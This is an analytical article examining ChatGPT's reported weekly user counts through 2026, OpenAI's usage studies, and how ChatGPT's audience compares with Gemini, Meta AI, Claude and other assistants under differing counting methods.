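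The target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 was ambitious but plausible. To reach it from 300 million in early December 2024, ChatGPT had to grow by about 9.8 percent a month. At that rate, it would have had about 770 million weekly users on 6 October 2025, when Altman announced more than 800 million. By this measure, ChatGPT was slightly ahead of schedule with less than three months left.

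But ChatGPT was ahead because of the surge in the spring. By October it was growing by about 7 percent a month, and it needed more than 8 percent a month to gain the last 200 million users in time. The gap was wider in absolute terms, since ChatGPT had been adding about 50 million users a month and now needed about 70 million. If it had kept adding 50 million a month, it would have reached a billion in early February 2026, roughly six weeks late. Because growth slowed, it was more than seven months late.

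OpenAI did not mention the target in its announcements during those months. Friar's January post, two and a half weeks after the deadline, gave no user total. At the end of March, in the post announcing $122 billion of new funding, OpenAI wrote that it would be "soon the fastest to 1 billion weekly active users". It reached that number four and a half months later.

The delay mattered mainly for OpenAI's valuation and its data centre plans. The Next Web noted that the user count supports the valuation ahead of the company's planned share sale, and called the delay the first real sign that the leader in consumer AI could fall short of its own forecasts. OpenAI also plans data centres years ahead, so a forecast that is seven months out can be expensive even if the users arrive quickly in the end, as they did here.

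### Whether OpenAI changed what it counted in September

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced at DevDay that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If the count passed a billion in early or mid-August, ChatGPT then gained about 130 million users a month, more than six times the rate of the previous ten months. Such a sudden change could mean that OpenAI had started counting something else.

OpenAI's announcement leaves some doubt about whether the 1.2 billion figure covers ChatGPT alone. OpenAI wrote that developers could offer new software inside ChatGPT "to our collective 1.2B weekly users", and "collective" might mean the combined users of all OpenAI's products. The Japanese version, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), supports that reading by translating the phrase as a total of 1.2 billion users, although it drops "weekly". *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*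 (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, instead omits "collective" and attributes all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT.

The rest of the sentence favours ПРАЙМ's reading, because it is about software that runs inside ChatGPT, which someone who used only another OpenAI product would never see. On that reading, "collective" could mean the audience that OpenAI shares with the developers.

Even on the broader reading, other products could explain only a small part of the increase. At the same event, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If the August total left out all of these users, the September total included all of them, and none of them used ordinary ChatGPT, they would account for about 35 million of the 200 million increase, or less than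 a fifth. Their real contribution must be much smaller, because many of them also use ordinary ChatGPT and the August announcement already covered all of OpenAI's products.

IT之家 also reported the 1.2 billion as ChatGPT's own figure, separately from the 35 million. By early November an OpenAI executive was also using it for ChatGPT alone. Most of the increase is probably real. A larger change of definition, such as counting people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, could in principle produce a jump this large, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests one.

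### What might have caused the jump

The total seems to have grown fastest in September. On 8 September Friar still wrote "more than one billion", and OpenAI usually updates its public figure when it passes another hundred million. If the count was below 1.1 billion that day and the 1.2 billion figure was not rounded up, ChatGPT gained at least 100 million users in the three weeks before DevDay. Friar's figure may have been some weeks old, in which case the rise was more gradual.

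The most obvious possible cause of the growth in September 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, the new OpenAI model that Friar praised near the start of the post. Friar also mentioned that another OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and that news reached people who do not normally follow AI. The timing of both events fits, but OpenAI has given no figure for September 2026 comparable to Altman's count of a million sign-ups in one hour for the 2025 image feature.

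Schools and universities also went back in those weeks, and students are among ChatGPT's most regular users. As a rough comparison, ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month between early August and early October 2025, the same as in the months before. A new school year may bring back tens of millions of students, but in 2025 it produced nothing like the jump of 2026.

### Growth since September

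On 2 November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, told the technology newsletter Big Technology that growth was speeding up. ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the previous 60 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which reported the interview.

Fry's claim that ChatGPT gained 200 million users in 60 days is hard to reconcile with the September announcement if the 60 days ended on the day Fry spoke. The period would then have begun on 3 September, and ChatGPT would have gained all 200 million users by 29 September, in under four weeks. OpenAI announced no further growth in the five weeks after that. Fry's claim could still be literally true, since ChatGPT had about 1 billion users at the start of the period and 1.2 billion at the end, but growth would have stopped by the time Fry described it as accelerating.

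A simpler explanation is that Fry was repeating a comparison from DevDay. Friar announced a billion active users on 31 July, exactly 60 days before the conference on 29 September, where OpenAI compared its new total with July's, as IT之家 reported. On this reading, the rate of 100 million every 30 days describes August and September, and Fry's remark does not cover October. The rate also relies on a July figure that may not be a weekly count, since Friar did not describe it as one. ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users at the time, so any error is probably small.

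Later statements suggest that growth has slowed again. On 3 December DoNews reported that OpenAI was still citing more than 1.2 billion users. If ChatGPT had continued to add 100 million users every 30 days after DevDay, it would have passed 1.4 billion by then.

That figure is a minimum, but OpenAI would probably have announced 1.3 billion if ChatGPT had reached it. If so, ChatGPT has gained fewer than 100 million weekly users since 29 September, or less than about 45 million a month. Growth since then could be anywhere from zero to nearly the pace of mid-2025.

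Outsiders may find it harder to follow the total from now on. According to Radar Digital, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told employees to prioritize a measure of expected future revenue and to treat the number of active users as less central to the company's success.

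## Who the users are and how much they use ChatGPT

In July 2025 about 700 million people sent ChatGPT roughly 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by OpenAI's researchers and David Deming. That is about 26 messages per person each week, or nearly four a day. *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*, a Tom's Guide article, cites an Axios report of 2.5 billion messages a day, which is 17.5 billion a week, or 25 per user.

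The average number of messages per user had barely changed while the number of users more than doubled. Seven months earlier, ChatGPT was receiving about a billion messages a day from 300 million weekly users, or about 23 a week each. Most of the growth in messages therefore came from new users. Americans were close to the average. They sent about 330 million messages a day, which is 22 a week each if 15 percent of users lived in the United States, as Friar indicated that August.

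Few users are likely to be near the average, though. An active user has to send at least one message but can send almost any number, so a few very heavy users can pull the average far above what most people send. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 out of 100 users send 5 messages a week, 25 send 30 and 5 send 300. The average is 26, as in the paper, but the typical user sends 5, and the five heaviest users send more than half of all the messages. OpenAI does not appear to have published the median or the share of messages that its heaviest users send.

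The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults how often they used chatbots in a survey between 17 and 23 February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). According to *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 4 percent used them almost constantly, 12 percent several times a day and 8 percent about once a day. Another 25 percent used them several times a week or less, and 51 percent never did, so about half of chatbot users didn't use them every day. The question covered all chatbots, so the figures for ChatGPT alone may differ.

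### Age, gender and country

In the same survey, 44 percent of American adults reported using ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Pew's older surveys instead asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, which would include those who tried it once and gave up, so current use may have grown by more than ten percentage points.

The survey provides a rough check on OpenAI's count. The United States has about 270 million adults, and 44 percent of them is just under 120 million. OpenAI was reporting 900 million weekly users that month, and 15 percent of that, the American share Friar gave, is 135 million. OpenAI's figure should be lower than the survey's, because some people who use ChatGPT don't use it every week. Teenagers and duplicate accounts could explain why it is higher, and the American share has probably fallen since Friar gave it. Still, the two figures are close enough that OpenAI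 is unlikely to be greatly exaggerating its count, at least in the United States.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 percent of Americans under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 and over. Daily use of chatbots in general was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 34 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). The share was 31 percent among those aged 18 to 29, 19 percent among those aged 50 to 64 and 7 percent among those over 65. Most Americans who don't use chatbots have no plans to start, and only 5 percent of them thought it highly likely that they would within a year.

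OpenAI's own data on age are global, but they measure messages instead of people. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (February 2026) attributes about a third of messages worldwide, and just under half of those in India, to users aged 18 to 24. Their share of users could be smaller. If they each sent twice as many messages as everyone else, they would send a third of the messages while making up only a fifth of users. The ages are also self-reported.

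In the first quarter of 2026, people under 35 still sent the most messages, but those over 35 were catching up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published on 6 August, found the same in the second quarter. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year. OpenAI described the worldwide rise as "a 5% higher share", which could mean a relative increase of 5 percent or an increase of five percentage points.

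OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so it infers it from first names and excludes names it can't classify. When it announced the working paper, OpenAI estimated that women made up 37 percent of users in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025. They were still a majority worldwide in June 2026, but not in every country. In India, a little over 40 percent of users had typically feminine names, and the male majority was even clearer in Pakistan and Bangladesh. In Brazil and Poland, women sent far more messages than men.

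OpenAI reported in June 2026 that most users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had increased their share fastest since July 2023. The number of users grew fastest in Africa and Asia over the same period. However, OpenAI gave only relative growth, and a region that started with few users could grow quickly and still have fewer than Europe.

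OpenAI's country rankings have a similar limitation. Each quarter it ranks countries by messages sent per person, so a country can climb because its own use grew or because use grew more slowly in the countries above it. In the first quarter of 2026, Japan rose from 43rd to 35th and Mexico from 60th to 54th. In the second quarter, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most.

### What people use ChatGPT for

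The working paper was the first large study of what people do with ChatGPT. Its researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from signed-in adults on individual plans and used software to sort the messages by topic and purpose, so that nobody had to read them. The sorting was based only on the conversations, so some of it was guesswork. For example, a request for help with a presentation might not show whether it was for an employer or for a wedding.

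Three topics accounted for more than three-quarters of messages. Search Engine Journal's *What OpenAI research reveals about future of search* puts practical guidance, such as advice and tutoring, at 29 percent, and writing and information-seeking at 24 percent each. Writing had been the largest topic in July 2024, at 36 percent. Programming and conversations about feelings, which get much of the press coverage, each made up a small share of messages.

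The researchers also divided messages by purpose. Users are "asking" when they want information or advice, "doing" when they want ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or code, and "expressing" when they share views or feelings without wanting information or output. OpenAI gave the split as 49, 40 and 11 percent. Search Engine Journal reported 51.6, 34.6 and 13.8 percent, probably because its figures describe the end of the study period and OpenAI's describe the whole of it. The software also rated how well each exchange went. Good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by 4.45 to 1 for asking and 2.76 to 1 for doing, so by that measure ChatGPT was better at answering questions than at completing tasks.

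About 30 percent of messages were related to work. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 to 73 percent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal. The number of work messages still rose, because the total grew by much more than the roughly 75 percent needed to offset the fall in the work share from 47 to 27 percent.

In its February report on India, OpenAI still put work at around 30 percent of ChatGPT use worldwide, and it found no break in the trend in early 2026. These figures understate work use because they leave out Codex and the plans that employers buy. The undercount may be growing, since programmers who move from ChatGPT to Codex drop out of the data even if they use AI just as much. Pew's survey, which counted use through any kind of account, found that 38 percent of employed American adults used chatbots for work, and that one in ten American adults used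 them for emotional support.

The fastest-growing use in the second quarter of 2026 was multimedia, meaning the creation, analysis and retrieval of images and other media. It reached 7.8 percent of messages worldwide, and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia, after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April. OpenAI also found that people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to do something when they were at work as when they were not.

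### Whether people use ChatGPT more over time

Right after giving the billion-user figure in July, Friar wrote that people use ChatGPT more deeply as they gain confidence in it. Six months after joining, they send about 50 percent more messages a day and use it for about twice as many types of work, TechRepublic reported. In September Friar repeated the claim more carefully: she limited it to individual plans, compared usage with the first month, and wrote of "distinct tasks", which may not be related to a job.

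The numbers come from the study OpenAI published on 30 June. OpenAI sampled 0.1 percent of the accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until the end of May. To measure how much people used ChatGPT, it compared how many messages a user had sent in the previous 28 days with how many they had sent in the 28 days after signing up. To measure variety, it sorted messages into 53 categories and compared how many categories a user had tried so far with how many they had tried in the first 28 days.

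OpenAI excluded from the study anyone who signed up but sent no messages in their first 28 days. It did not explain how it treated people who used ChatGPT in the first month and later stopped. If it counted them as sending zero messages, the 50 percent increase applies to nearly everyone who started using ChatGPT. If it dropped them, the increase applies only to those who stayed.

The difference can reverse the result. Suppose ten people sign up in the same month. Researchers call such a group a cohort.

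| Month after sign-up | People still using ChatGPT | Messages a day per remaining user | Messages a day from the whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

By month 6, six of the ten users have left. The four who remain each send 50 percent more messages than the average user did in month 1, but the cohort as a whole sends 40 percent fewer. The average across all ten has fallen from 4 messages a day to 2.4.

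The average number of messages per user can rise even if nobody sends more. Suppose five people send 6 messages a day and five send 2, for an average of 4. If the five light users leave and the others don't change, the average rises to 6. OpenAI can avoid this problem by comparing the remaining users with their own first month, and its description suggests that it did. That comparison would still leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT.

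The result also depends on whether OpenAI averaged the users' ratios or added up their messages first, which it did not specify. If one person goes from 1 message a day to 3 and another goes from 20 to 10, their ratios are 3 and 0.5. The average is 1.75, an increase of 75 percent, but their combined total falls from 21 messages a day to 13.

The 50 percent increase probably describes only the people who stayed. If half of a cohort had left after six months, the other half would have to send three times the original average to raise the whole cohort's use by 50 percent, and OpenAI would have had good reason to point out such a large increase. Nick Turley said in March 2026 that people who quit early often return months later, according to notes on an interview in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). But the notes give no numbers, and without them nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether a typical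 cohort's total use rises or falls.

Part of the increase may have come from a better product rather than users' growing confidence. Only accounts created by about the end of November 2025 were six months old when the data ended, so the six-month result comes from people who joined within less than seven weeks of each other. Many of them reached six months just after OpenAI released Images 2.0, and a popular new feature can make everyone send more messages, including people who joined the week before.

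The claim about variety is weaker than the one about messages, because the number of categories someone has ever tried can't go down. If a person uses ChatGPT for three kinds of task every month, but each month replaces one of them with one they haven't tried before, their tally after six months is eight. That is more than double the original three, even though they still do only three kinds of task a month. Someone who quits keeps the tally they had. OpenAI could have avoided this by counting only the categories each person used in the sixth month.

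### Voice, images and search

Adam Fry said at a dinner OpenAI hosted in New York on 2 November 2026 that about 250 million people a week were using ChatGPT by voice, roughly a fifth of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure includes dictation as well as spoken conversation, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an automated summary of Fry's interview with Big Technology. Someone who dictated a single message would therefore count.

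Users were also creating 1.5 billion images a week, an average of 1.25 per weekly user, though presumably many people make none and others make dozens.

Fry claimed that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Fry defining a search as "anything that a user would have traditionally gone to a traditional search engine for". *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes another definition from Fry: "Every time you ask a question and go search the web, that's a search."

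These definitions give different totals. People have long used Google to look up the meaning of a word, but ChatGPT can usually answer without searching the web, so such questions fit only the broader definition. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, says that Fry's count excludes definitions and simple instructions. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* adds that the count excludes requests purely about writing or code. Both descriptions suggest that Fry used the narrower definition. But ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked, as Ehsan notes, so even that count depends partly on how OpenAI designs the product.

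Fry did not give a figure for Google or specify a period or region. Ehsan cites an estimate by Ahrefs, which makes search marketing software, that Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion a day, or about 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. In mid-2025 the average user sent about 25 messages a week, and only a quarter of those were requests for information. For users to average 16 web searches a week, they must now be sending many more messages, or ChatGPT must be searching the web for most of them. OpenAI could also have used a lower figure for Google, or counted each search separately when ChatGPT runs several to answer one question.

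Outside estimates are lower. In February the search-marketing company Ahrefs put ChatGPT's volume of traditional search queries at about 12 percent of Google's, and another, seoClarity, put it at 7.5 percent. ChatGPT has grown since then. If Ahrefs used message totals from July 2025, as it did in another calculation, the rise from 700 million to 1.2 billion users would have brought its estimate to about 20 percent by November, assuming Google's volume stayed the same. But Google's volume has been growing, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that queries were increasing at the fastest rate in five years. A fifth is therefore plausible, if a little high, for everything that people might once have typed into a search engine. It is much less plausible if Fry meant only the questions for which ChatGPT searches the web.

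## How ChatGPT compares with rival assistants and older apps

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have more than a billion users, according to the companies that make them. Meta offers its assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. ChatGPT is probably the most used of the three. OpenAI counts its users over a week, while Google and Meta count theirs over a month, and a billion is easier to reach over the longer period.

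### The latest figures

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026. The earnings release said Gemini had "one billion users" but did not state the period over which they were counted. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, found the period in the accompanying presentation, which lists more than a billion monthly active users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the figure without the period, so its readers could not tell that Google and OpenAI count users over different periods.

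Rijo calculates that Gemini gained about 50 million users between July and October. The real gain was probably larger, because Gemini had already passed a billion users by 11 August, when Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). It had gained about 37 million users a month over the previous nine and a half months. At that rate, it would have had almost 1.1 billion by the end of October, which Google could still report as more than one billion.

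Meta's total is older, dating from 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI that May, according to NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*, and said "more than a billion" in October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). On the October 2026 call, he said the time each person spends with Meta AI had doubled since April, but he does not seem to have given a new number of users, judging by the Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

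Anthropic does not publish a user total for Claude, so only outside estimates exist. The News in Data found a figure for Grok, xAI's assistant, in the share-sale filing of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. SpaceX does not explain in the filing how it counts people who use Grok within the social network X.

The table's figures for several smaller assistants come from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, a review of internet use that relies on estimates by the research firm Similarweb for August 2025. They are more than a year old and may now be far too low.

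| Assistant | Latest total | Counted over | Date | Source | Part of another product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | More than 1.2 billion | Week | December 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly not |
| Gemini (Google) | More than 1 billion | Month | October 2026 | Alphabet, in Rijo | Partly: Android, Chrome, Search, Workspace |
| Meta AI (Meta) | More than 1 billion | Month | October 2025 | Meta | Yes: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger |
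| Claude (Anthropic) | About 245 million (outside estimate) | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower, in The News in Data | Mostly not |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million | Month | March 2026 | SpaceX, in The News in Data | Yes: X |
| Quark (Alibaba) | 150 million | Month | April 2025 | Alibaba, in DataReportal | Partly: a search and browser app |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | About 60 million app users outside China (outside estimate) | Month | August 2025 | Similarweb, in DataReportal | No |
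| Copilot (Microsoft) | Fewer than 39 million app users outside China (outside estimate) | Month | August 2025 | Similarweb, in DataReportal | Yes: Windows and Office |

The Copilot figure is an upper limit. Copilot did not make DataReportal's list of the five most used AI apps, and the fifth, Grok, had 38.9 million monthly users. DataReportal left out Microsoft 365 Copilot, which helps with Word and PowerPoint documents, so the limit covers only the standalone Copilot chatbot.

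International rankings miss most users of the main Chinese assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, because the Similarweb estimates in the review do not cover China. A July 2025 report that DataReportal cites put the number of people using "AI agents" in China at 250 million. The Chinese assistants hardly compete with ChatGPT for users, since China blocks ChatGPT.

### Comparing a weekly total with a monthly one

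In August 2026 ChatGPT and Gemini seemed to reach a billion users almost together. Google announced a billion monthly users for Gemini on 11 August. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), published the same day, reported that OpenAI had said on 6 August that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. This supports the earlier of the two August dates for the weekly milestone, a week before OpenAI announced Dali Rajic's appointment.

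ChatGPT was ahead of Gemini, because its monthly total must have been higher than its weekly one. DataReportal estimated from Similarweb's data that ChatGPT had about 1.3 times as many monthly as weekly users in August 2025, while Seufert suggested a ratio of two or more. Ratios of 1.3 to 2 would turn 1.2 billion weekly users into about 1.6 to 2.4 billion monthly users. If Gemini's users came back as often as ChatGPT's, its billion monthly users would mean about 500 to 770 million a week, but Google has not published a weekly count to compare with this estimate.

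Readers can still rank ChatGPT and Gemini without knowing either ratio. A product with 1.2 billion weekly users has at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and Google would probably have announced 1.2 billion if Gemini had reached it by late October. The same reasoning would not have worked in the spring, when OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users and Google 900 million monthly users. ChatGPT's minimum monthly total was then barely above Gemini's total, so small differences in what each company counts could have decided the order.

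Those differences probably favour Gemini. In OpenAI's published research, a user has to send a message to count as active. SiliconANGLE noted that Google has not explained its definition. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* describes the total as people who open the Gemini app or its website. If opening either one is enough, Google counts some people whom OpenAI would leave out.

### Assistants that come with another product

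Most people have to go to a website or install an app to start using ChatGPT, while Meta AI appears in apps that people already open every day. About 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in October 2025, so Meta AI could reach a billion monthly users if fewer than three in ten of them tried it once a month.

This helps explain how quickly Meta AI grew. McKay's *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users* reports that it went from 500 million monthly users in September 2024 to a billion in May 2025. Zuckerberg told shareholders that a billion "doesn't seem like it's at scale for us", which makes sense for a company whose other products have three times as many users.

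Assistant use is also harder to identify inside another app. DataReportal excludes the use of Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook from its totals because it cannot distinguish that use from ordinary searches in those apps. Someone typing in the search bar may want an answer from Meta AI or may be looking for a friend.

Meta's newer product, the personal agent Muse, has grown more slowly because people have to set it up. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first month and a half. Zuckerberg says about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use it on any given day. Even with Meta's apps to promote it, Muse had about one percent as many users as Meta AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Muse is new and Meta has held back its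 worldwide release because it needs so much computing power.

Many people choose to install the Gemini app or visit its website, but Google has also built Gemini into Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. SiliconANGLE notes that Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant, Android's older voice assistant, which Google planned to shut down on phones in September 2026. Someone who has long asked their phone for the weather could therefore become a Gemini user without choosing to.

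It is unclear how many people joined Gemini this way. The Next Web notes that the total excludes use of Gemini in Gmail and Docs, and also excludes AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users. But neither Google nor the news reports explain whether Google counts a spoken request to an Android phone as opening the Gemini app.

Google's own data suggest that Gemini's user count depends heavily on Android. Only a little over 100 million of its billion users, about a tenth, are on iPhones and iPads, where people have to install it themselves. By comparison, iPhones make up roughly a quarter of the world's smartphones. According to Google, 63 percent of Gemini users talk to it, compared with about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users. That difference would make sense if many people use Gemini mainly as their phone's voice assistant, though the companies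 may define voice use differently.

People who arrive through a default setting can still become regular users. Gemini's daily users tripled in a year, according to The Next Web, while its monthly users grew from 400 million in May 2025 by a factor of 2.5 over a slightly longer period. If both figures are right, the average user was coming back more often. Gemini also produces more than 150 million images a day, or about 1.05 billion a week. That is about 70% of the 1.5 billion a week that ChatGPT's users were creating in November, though Gemini probably had many fewer weekly users.

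### How research firms estimate user numbers

Because companies choose their own definitions of an active user, The News in Data compared assistants using estimates by Sensor Tower, which applies one method to all of them. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Gemini had 662 million. Google had announced 900 million for Gemini that month, about 36 percent more than Sensor Tower's estimate.

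Research firms cannot see the companies' own records, so they estimate usage from a sample of people. Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide, according to The Information. Broadly, a firm records which apps and websites the people in its sample use, adjusts for groups that are over- or under-represented, such as young people or Americans, and scales the results up to the whole population.

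With a sample that large, chance causes very little error. Suppose 5 million randomly chosen people represent 5 billion internet users, so that each stands for a thousand. If 245,000 of them use Claude, the estimate is 245 million. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.049 and n = 5 million, the margin of error is about one million users either way at the 95 percent confidence level.

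Estimates for the same product often differ by far more than that, so most of the error must have other causes. People who let a research firm track their phones may not be typical. Employers often forbid tracking software on work computers, which would hide some people who use AI mainly at work. A firm that records when an app is open may also miss an assistant that someone activates with a button or spoken command.

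Outside estimates for Gemini may be so much lower than Google's total because they miss use of that last kind. In November 2025, according to The Information, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 346 million monthly users. Google had announced 650 million the month before. Sensor Tower's estimate was 53 percent of Google's figure then and 74 percent the following May. The gap may have narrowed because more people had begun opening the app itself or because Sensor Tower had improved its method. Gemini grew by 91 percent in those six months by Sensor Tower's estimate, but by 38 percent by Google's count.

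Sensor Tower's November estimate of 810 million monthly ChatGPT users also looks too low, because The Information put even the weekly total close to 900 million by the time it published that estimate. Sensor Tower may have missed some users, or OpenAI's count may include many duplicates.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can make the gap between assistants look smaller than it is. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) compares Google's figure of 750 million monthly users for Gemini with the estimate of 810 million for ChatGPT, a difference of 60 million. When Sensor Tower's method is used for both, the difference in November was 464 million.

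Similarweb estimates app and website use separately. In August 2025 it put ChatGPT at 557 million monthly app users and 489 million website visitors. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The total must lie between 557 million, if every website visitor also used the app, and 1.05 billion, if none did. Similarweb counts website visitors by "device identities", so one person with a laptop and a tablet can count as two visitors.

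In the same data, Gemini had 70 million app users and 122 million website visitors, or at most 192 million users in total, although Google had reported 400 million three months earlier. ChatGPT had about eight times as many app users as Gemini but only four times as many website visitors. The website ratio may be more accurate, because operating systems don't interfere with the measurement of website visits.

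Apptopia, which specialises in mobile apps, bases its models on app-store data, such as download rankings, and on figures that developers share with it. Nolan points out that app data don't cover the API, which many companies use to access AI models.

### Why estimates for Claude differ so much

Published estimates of Claude's monthly users in 2026 range from 56 million to 245 million, and both of those numbers come from Sensor Tower.

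| Estimate | Research firm | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | Sensor Tower | April to June 2026 | The app |
| 157 million | Similarweb | August 2026 | Mobile apps |
| 245 million | Sensor Tower | May 2026 | Probably the app and the website |

ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* gives the lowest figure and specifies that it is for Claude's app. The News in Data gives the highest. Its notes on method describe Similarweb's estimate as "mobile apps only" but don't say the same of Sensor Tower's. Both figures are from the same firm and period, so the higher one most likely includes people who use Claude in a web browser.

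That would mean at least 189 million people used Claude only on the web, more than three times as many as used the app. For ChatGPT, Sensor Tower's estimates for the app and for the whole product seem to differ by no more than about 10 percent. Claude could plausibly have a much larger share of web-only users because many of its users are programmers who work at a computer. DataReportal quotes Anthropic's finding that 37 to 40 percent of conversations with Claude concerned computing and mathematics. But a gap this wide leaves some doubt, which only a breakdown from Sensor Tower would settle.

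Similarweb's estimate for Claude's app is almost three times Sensor Tower's lower one, mostly because Similarweb's is for August and Sensor Tower's is for May. Both cover apps, so app-only counting can't explain the difference. Similarweb estimates that Claude's app grew by an average of about 27 percent a month in the year to August. At that rate, it would have had about 77 million users in May, only about 20 million more than Sensor Tower estimated.

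### Falling share and rising totals

Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of the AI app market fell by about a third in the year to January 2026, to 45.3 percent, and that Gemini gained less than half of the lost share. Grok gained more than Gemini, rising from 1.6 to 15.2 percent, Nolan reported. The two apps' gains account for all of ChatGPT's loss, so the other apps as a group gained no share.

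By OpenAI's announced totals, ChatGPT had about 2.5 times as many weekly users at the end of that year as at the start. If its app grew at the same rate, the fall in ChatGPT's share implies that the whole market grew to about 3.8 times its earlier size and that its rivals together grew nearly sevenfold.

Grok's share is hard to reconcile with other figures. In Apptopia's data, it was 60 percent the size of Gemini's in January 2026. But Grok had 117 million monthly users in March, by its owner's count, while Gemini had 750 million in February, more than six times as many. Nolan does not say whether Apptopia's shares refer to users, downloads or something else, or which countries they cover. Grok might do better in a count of daily users, or of users in the United States only.

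An assistant's market share can also fall without it losing any users, if some of them start using a second assistant. Suppose ten people use only ChatGPT, which gives it 100 percent of the market. If six of them start using Gemini as well, the two apps have sixteen users between them, counting six people twice. ChatGPT's share falls to 62.5 percent, even though all ten people still use it.

Apptopia found that one in five AI users had more than one app. Sensor Tower looked at American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026. A month later, they were using the ChatGPT app only 5 percent less than their average over the previous eight months, ICT Business reported. Most of them seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. The true effect may be larger, because their use of ChatGPT might otherwise have grown.

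DataReportal avoids double counting by measuring the proportion of AI assistant users who use ChatGPT at all. In August 2025, this was roughly four in five among users of a selection of leading assistants outside China. That proportion can stay the same while ChatGPT's market share falls.

Comscore, which measures media audiences, has newer estimates of how Americans divided their prompts among seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, and Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent, according to Rijo. Comscore did not publish its sample size or a margin of error.

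These figures aren't directly comparable with Apptopia's, because Apptopia measures share of app use and Comscore measures share of prompts. For January 2026, Apptopia gave ChatGPT 45.3 percent and Comscore gave it 70 percent. A person who asks ChatGPT twenty questions and Gemini one counts equally for both in a share of users, but almost entirely for ChatGPT in a share of prompts.

Comscore's result is more worrying for OpenAI than Apptopia's. Apptopia's could mean only that people were trying more apps, but Comscore's suggests that Americans were also taking a larger share of their questions to other assistants. ChatGPT may still have received more American prompts in June than in January, but only if the total for all seven assistants grew by more than 40 percent. Worldwide, ChatGPT's weekly users rose by only about a tenth between February and July.

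### Which product reached a billion users fastest

ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than the large social networks, but Meta AI was faster still. The News in Data counted the months from each product's launch to its first billion users.

| Product | Launch date | Months to a billion | Users counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 | Month |
| Gemini | 21 March 2023, as Bard | 41 | Month |
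| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 44 | Week |
| TikTok | September 2017 | 49 | Month |
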